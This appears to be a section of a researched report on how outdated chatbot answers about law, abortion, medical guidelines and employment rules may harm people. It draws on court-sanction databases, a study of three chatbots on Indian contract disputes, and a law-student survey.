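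Salon reports that little data has been published on how many people use AI to find out about abortion. Two abortion-rights groups, Plan C and I Need An A, do get visitors from ChatGPT, and I Need An A's founder says these referrals have grown considerably over two years. But the referrals are partly evidence that people check, since anyone who clicks through to these sites has looked beyond the chatbot's answer.

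Court records show who gets into trouble over legal questions. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in Charlotin's database in October 2026, and 885 of them (59%) involved people representing themselves. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that a model may base its answer on such a person's mistaken idea of the law. This prediction fits the finding that GPT-5 often accepted false details in questions about the news.

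### Outdated law in court filings

Courts leave a better record of AI errors than clinics or employers do, because opposing lawyers check each other's citations and judges explain their decisions in writing. Charlotin's database collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false AI output, along with some in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. It had 2,184 entries on October 10, 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026.

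Charlotin labels each entry by type of error. "Outdated Advice" covers repealed laws and overturned cases, while "Fabricated" covers invented cases, laws and documents. Of 250 entries dated between November 2025 and May 2026, 8 (3%) are labeled "Outdated Advice" and 213 (85%) "Fabricated". The true share of outdated law could easily be half or twice as large, because these entries come from five runs of consecutive decisions, not a random sample. At 3%, the whole database would contain about 70 "Outdated Advice" entries.

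These are the eight, with the number of other errors that Charlotin lists for each:

| Case | Who filed | Outdated law | Other errors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Heimkes v. Fairhope* (Alabama) | lawyer | overturned case | 2 | reprimand, bar referral, $55,597 in costs |
| *Lewis v. Eagle County* (Colorado) | lawyer | repealed law | 8 | $28,000 in fine and costs |
| *Tolbert v. State* (Georgia) | lawyer | overturned case | 4 | bar referral, extra training |
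| *Coleman v. Nexo* (Indiana) | self-represented | repealed law | 1 | warning |
| *Riverchase v. Goldwyn* (Kansas) | self-represented | overturned case | 5 | warning |
| *Braica v. Frankowski* (Connecticut) | self-represented | overturned case | 11 | briefs struck, warning |
| *Berg v. Wondra* (Oregon) | self-represented | two overturned cases | 3 | warning |
| *B… S…* (Québec) | self-represented | repealed law | 3 | none listed |

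All eight filings also contained invented, misquoted or misrepresented material, so it's hard to say how much harm the outdated law caused. In *Heimkes*, the lawyer had used CoCounsel, an AI tool from Westlaw, and the filing also included an invented case. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes what appears to be the same decision. The court recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the attorney incompetent to practice. It also ordered the attorney to pay for the time that opposing counsel had spent on AI fabrications, though the overturned case may have added little to that amount.

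Outcomes depended more on who filed than on the kind of error. All three lawyers had to pay or faced a bar referral, while the worst outcome for a self-represented person was a warning and struck briefs. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports a similar pattern in New York. *Heimkes* was also unusually expensive compared with the median of $3,000 that Vaquill AI found among American entries involving a lawyer and a payment.

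The error in *Buckeye Trust v. PCIT*, an Indian case from December 2024, is more worrying because it got into the judgment itself. The decision relied on a repealed law and misrepresented other authorities, apparently because the judge had repeated material from one side's counsel. The judgment was reportedly withdrawn, and both parties had to argue the case again at a new hearing.

The 3% probably understates how often AI-assisted filings rely on outdated law. An overruled case is harder to catch than an invented one because anyone who looks it up will find a real case. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) similarly contrasts plain fakes with "trickier" misstatements of law from real cases. Judges also have less reason to suspect AI when a filing cites an overruled case, since lawyers made that mistake long before chatbots existed. A filing whose only error is outdated law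 may therefore never enter the database. This could explain why all eight filings had other errors, and why the Irish case, with none listed, is unusual.

### Sixty contract cases and 380 law students

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* looks at both wrong legal answers and the people who might rely on them. In early 2026, researchers tested ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, Perplexity's free version and the Meta AI assistant in WhatsApp, all in the form that ordinary users see. They wrote 60 short disputes based mostly on well-known contract cases, with the names, dates and places removed. They told each tool to answer as a senior Indian jurist and give a definite verdict, the relevant statute and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

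The last ten disputes concerned a 2018 amendment and related newer law. Before the amendment, Indian courts could choose whether to order "specific performance", which means making a party carry out a contract instead of paying damages. The amendment requires them to order it, with some exceptions. The table shows how many disputes each tool got right, followed by its errors across all 60.

| Subject (ten disputes each) | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Meta AI |
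|---|---|---|---|
| Offer and acceptance | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Capacity and consent | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Consideration and lawful purpose | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Discharge and frustration | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Damages and contract terms | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 2018 amendment and newer law | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| **Total errors** | **7** | **14** | **19** |
| **Errors with confidence of 9 or 10** | **4** | **9** | **19** |

Accuracy was between 80% and 100% on the first two subjects and between 50% and 70% on the newest law. It declined gradually across all six subjects, although the paper presents the difference as a sharp drop. Each tool made only one more error on the amendment than on damages, where most of the law is much older, so the study is weak evidence that the change in the law caused the errors.

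In one dispute, a buyer replaces a seller who broke a contract, gives no notice and then sues for the extra cost. The buyer can't recover the money because the amended law requires at least 30 days' written notice. Perplexity's answer included a seven-day period that was invented rather than outdated. A buyer who waited only seven days could lose the claim.

The other error did involve outdated law. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the amendment doesn't apply to earlier contracts, but it recalled that ruling in late 2024 and left the question open. Meta AI treated the question as settled and gave its answer a confidence of 10.

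A confident tone could make people more likely to rely on a wrong answer. Meta AI gave a confidence score of 9 or 10 for all 19 of its errors, so users could not have spotted them from a low score. The prompt may have encouraged this confidence by asking for a definite verdict from someone with the standing of a Supreme Court judge. An ordinary question might have produced a more cautious answer.

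The second half of the study surveyed 380 Indian law students, but it never showed them the wrong answers. It therefore can't tell us what students do with outdated law. It asked instead about invented citations:

- 42% had come across them several times, 37% occasionally and 21% never.
- Those who had seen several gave themselves an average of 4.2 out of 5 for checking citations by hand, compared with 2.8 for those who had seen none.
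- 53% said they only sometimes checked AI output.
- 82% knew that citing an invented case could put them in contempt of court, but 71% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

The paper suggests that students start checking citations after a bad experience. It is just as plausible that checking leads to the bad experience, because students who check more citations will discover more fakes. The students volunteered and reported their own habits, so the real rate of checking may be lower. Looking up a case in a law report shows that it exists, but may not show that a later court has overruled it.

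### Abortion, medicine, travel and work

Outside the courts, the most specific account of harm is hypothetical. Kelly Baden of the Guttmacher Institute described to Salon a person in Louisiana, which bans abortion, who could still get one in Florida or Georgia in the first six weeks of pregnancy. If a chatbot's wrong answer made that person miss the limit, they would have to travel farther and pay more. Such harm is plausible, since models did barely better than guessing about states with six-week limits, but old data is only one possible reason for a wrong answer.

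An outdated answer would not always put the person who asked in legal danger. A chatbot that still describes abortion as legal in North Dakota could send a woman to look for care there, but the state's ban punishes providers, not patients. A provider has strong reasons to ask a lawyer rather than a chatbot. The more likely harm to the woman is lost time.

Outdated medical advice could also delay treatment. A real patient like the 36-year-old man in the hepatitis B test might not ask about treatment if a chatbot gave him the 2015 rule. A doctor could catch the mistake, because antiviral drugs need a prescription, but not if the patient consulted the chatbot instead of making an appointment. KFF notes that OpenAI faces lawsuits from people who say that relatives harmed or killed themselves after using ChatGPT, but those lawsuits concern conversations about mental health, not outdated guidelines.

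Following an outdated pandemic rule usually did little harm. But hypothetically, an unvaccinated traveler could have given up a trip to the United States after May 2023 because a chatbot still described vaccination as required, and the only trace would have been an unsold ticket.

Employers and workers face different risks. An employer who relied on the EEOC's 1979 affirmative action guidelines after July 2026 would have lost the good-faith defense they once provided. Some workers who sue without a lawyer have received warnings or sanctions for AI errors in their filings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. Several courts have said that checking such filings takes time away from the dispute. Bloomberg Law's *AI Legal Misinformation Is Hurting Injury and Bankruptcy Clients* warns that injured people could reject fair settlements and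 that debtors could file for bankruptcy when they don't qualify. Despite its title, the article describes possible harms rather than particular clients' cases.

### Why the harm is hard to see

People who act on an outdated answer may never learn that it was outdated. If a chatbot still lists the extra evidence that some courts required of majority-group workers before *Ames*, such a worker with a good discrimination claim may decide not to sue. Without a lawsuit, no court or opponent would check the answer, and the worker would have no reason to complain.

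Even when harm is evident, it can be hard to attribute to outdated answers because other causes may contribute. KFF points out that the CDC's January 2026 decision to stop recommending the flu vaccine for every child could lower vaccination rates. False claims about the vaccine were spreading at the same time, and only 56% of parents in a KFF and Washington Post survey considered it important for local children to get it. A judge later suspended the CDC's shorter schedule. If fewer children got the vaccine, researchers could not tell from the totals how many parents had skipped it because a chatbot still gave them that schedule.

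To trace an injury to an outdated answer, researchers would need the dated conversation, the rule in force that day and a record of what the person did next. They would also need to know what the person would have done otherwise. Helplines and clinics could collect some of this by asking callers where they got their information and keeping a copy of the answer. The teenager's call about abortion came to light this way.

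### The case that the harm is small

Recorded errors are rare compared with the number of court cases. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* compares about 955 American entries in Charlotin's database with 40 million cases filed since January 2023, or roughly one entry for every 41,000 cases. If 3% of the entries involve outdated law, it accounts for about one entry per 1.4 million cases. LexBlog cautions that courts don't catch every error and that most of the 40 million cases may have involved no AI. The low rate of recorded errors therefore doesn't show that AI seldom causes the problem.

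Bad citations also don't always decide a case. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite AI errors "because they were right on the merits". Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. The errors often burdened others. Opponents and courts had to spend time on them, and some clients had a great deal at stake, such as their liberty or parental rights.

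Search should prevent many outdated answers, and it helps most when a current page is easy to find and clearly replaces the old rule. It helped all ten models in Epstein's July 2026 test on Australian medical rules, but it hardly improved answers about state abortion law. Perplexity, which looks up web pages, still got four of the ten newer Indian disputes wrong.

Users can also check what they read, and the referrals to abortion-rights sites suggest that some do. Lawyers have a duty to check, yet the three in the table still cited outdated law in their filings. Overturned cases are harder to spot for people without legal training, because they need to know that cases can be overturned and where to look.

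Outdated advice also comes from sources besides chatbots. Some doctors in the Vanderbilt messages had departed from current antibiotic guidelines, and old editions of official guidance stay online for years. Pfefferkorn points out that good lawyers made occasional mistakes long before AI. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may have no source of advice except a chatbot, and could be better off with a tool that is usually right, even if some of its answers are outdated.

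Chatbot answers often lack the date that an old web page usually has. A popular model can also give the same outdated rule to thousands of people, while a doctor who missed an update misinforms only their own patients. Researchers could compare chatbots with the sources people would otherwise have used, such as search engines, helplines and professionals, by asking each the same questions about recently changed rules and counting the outdated answers.
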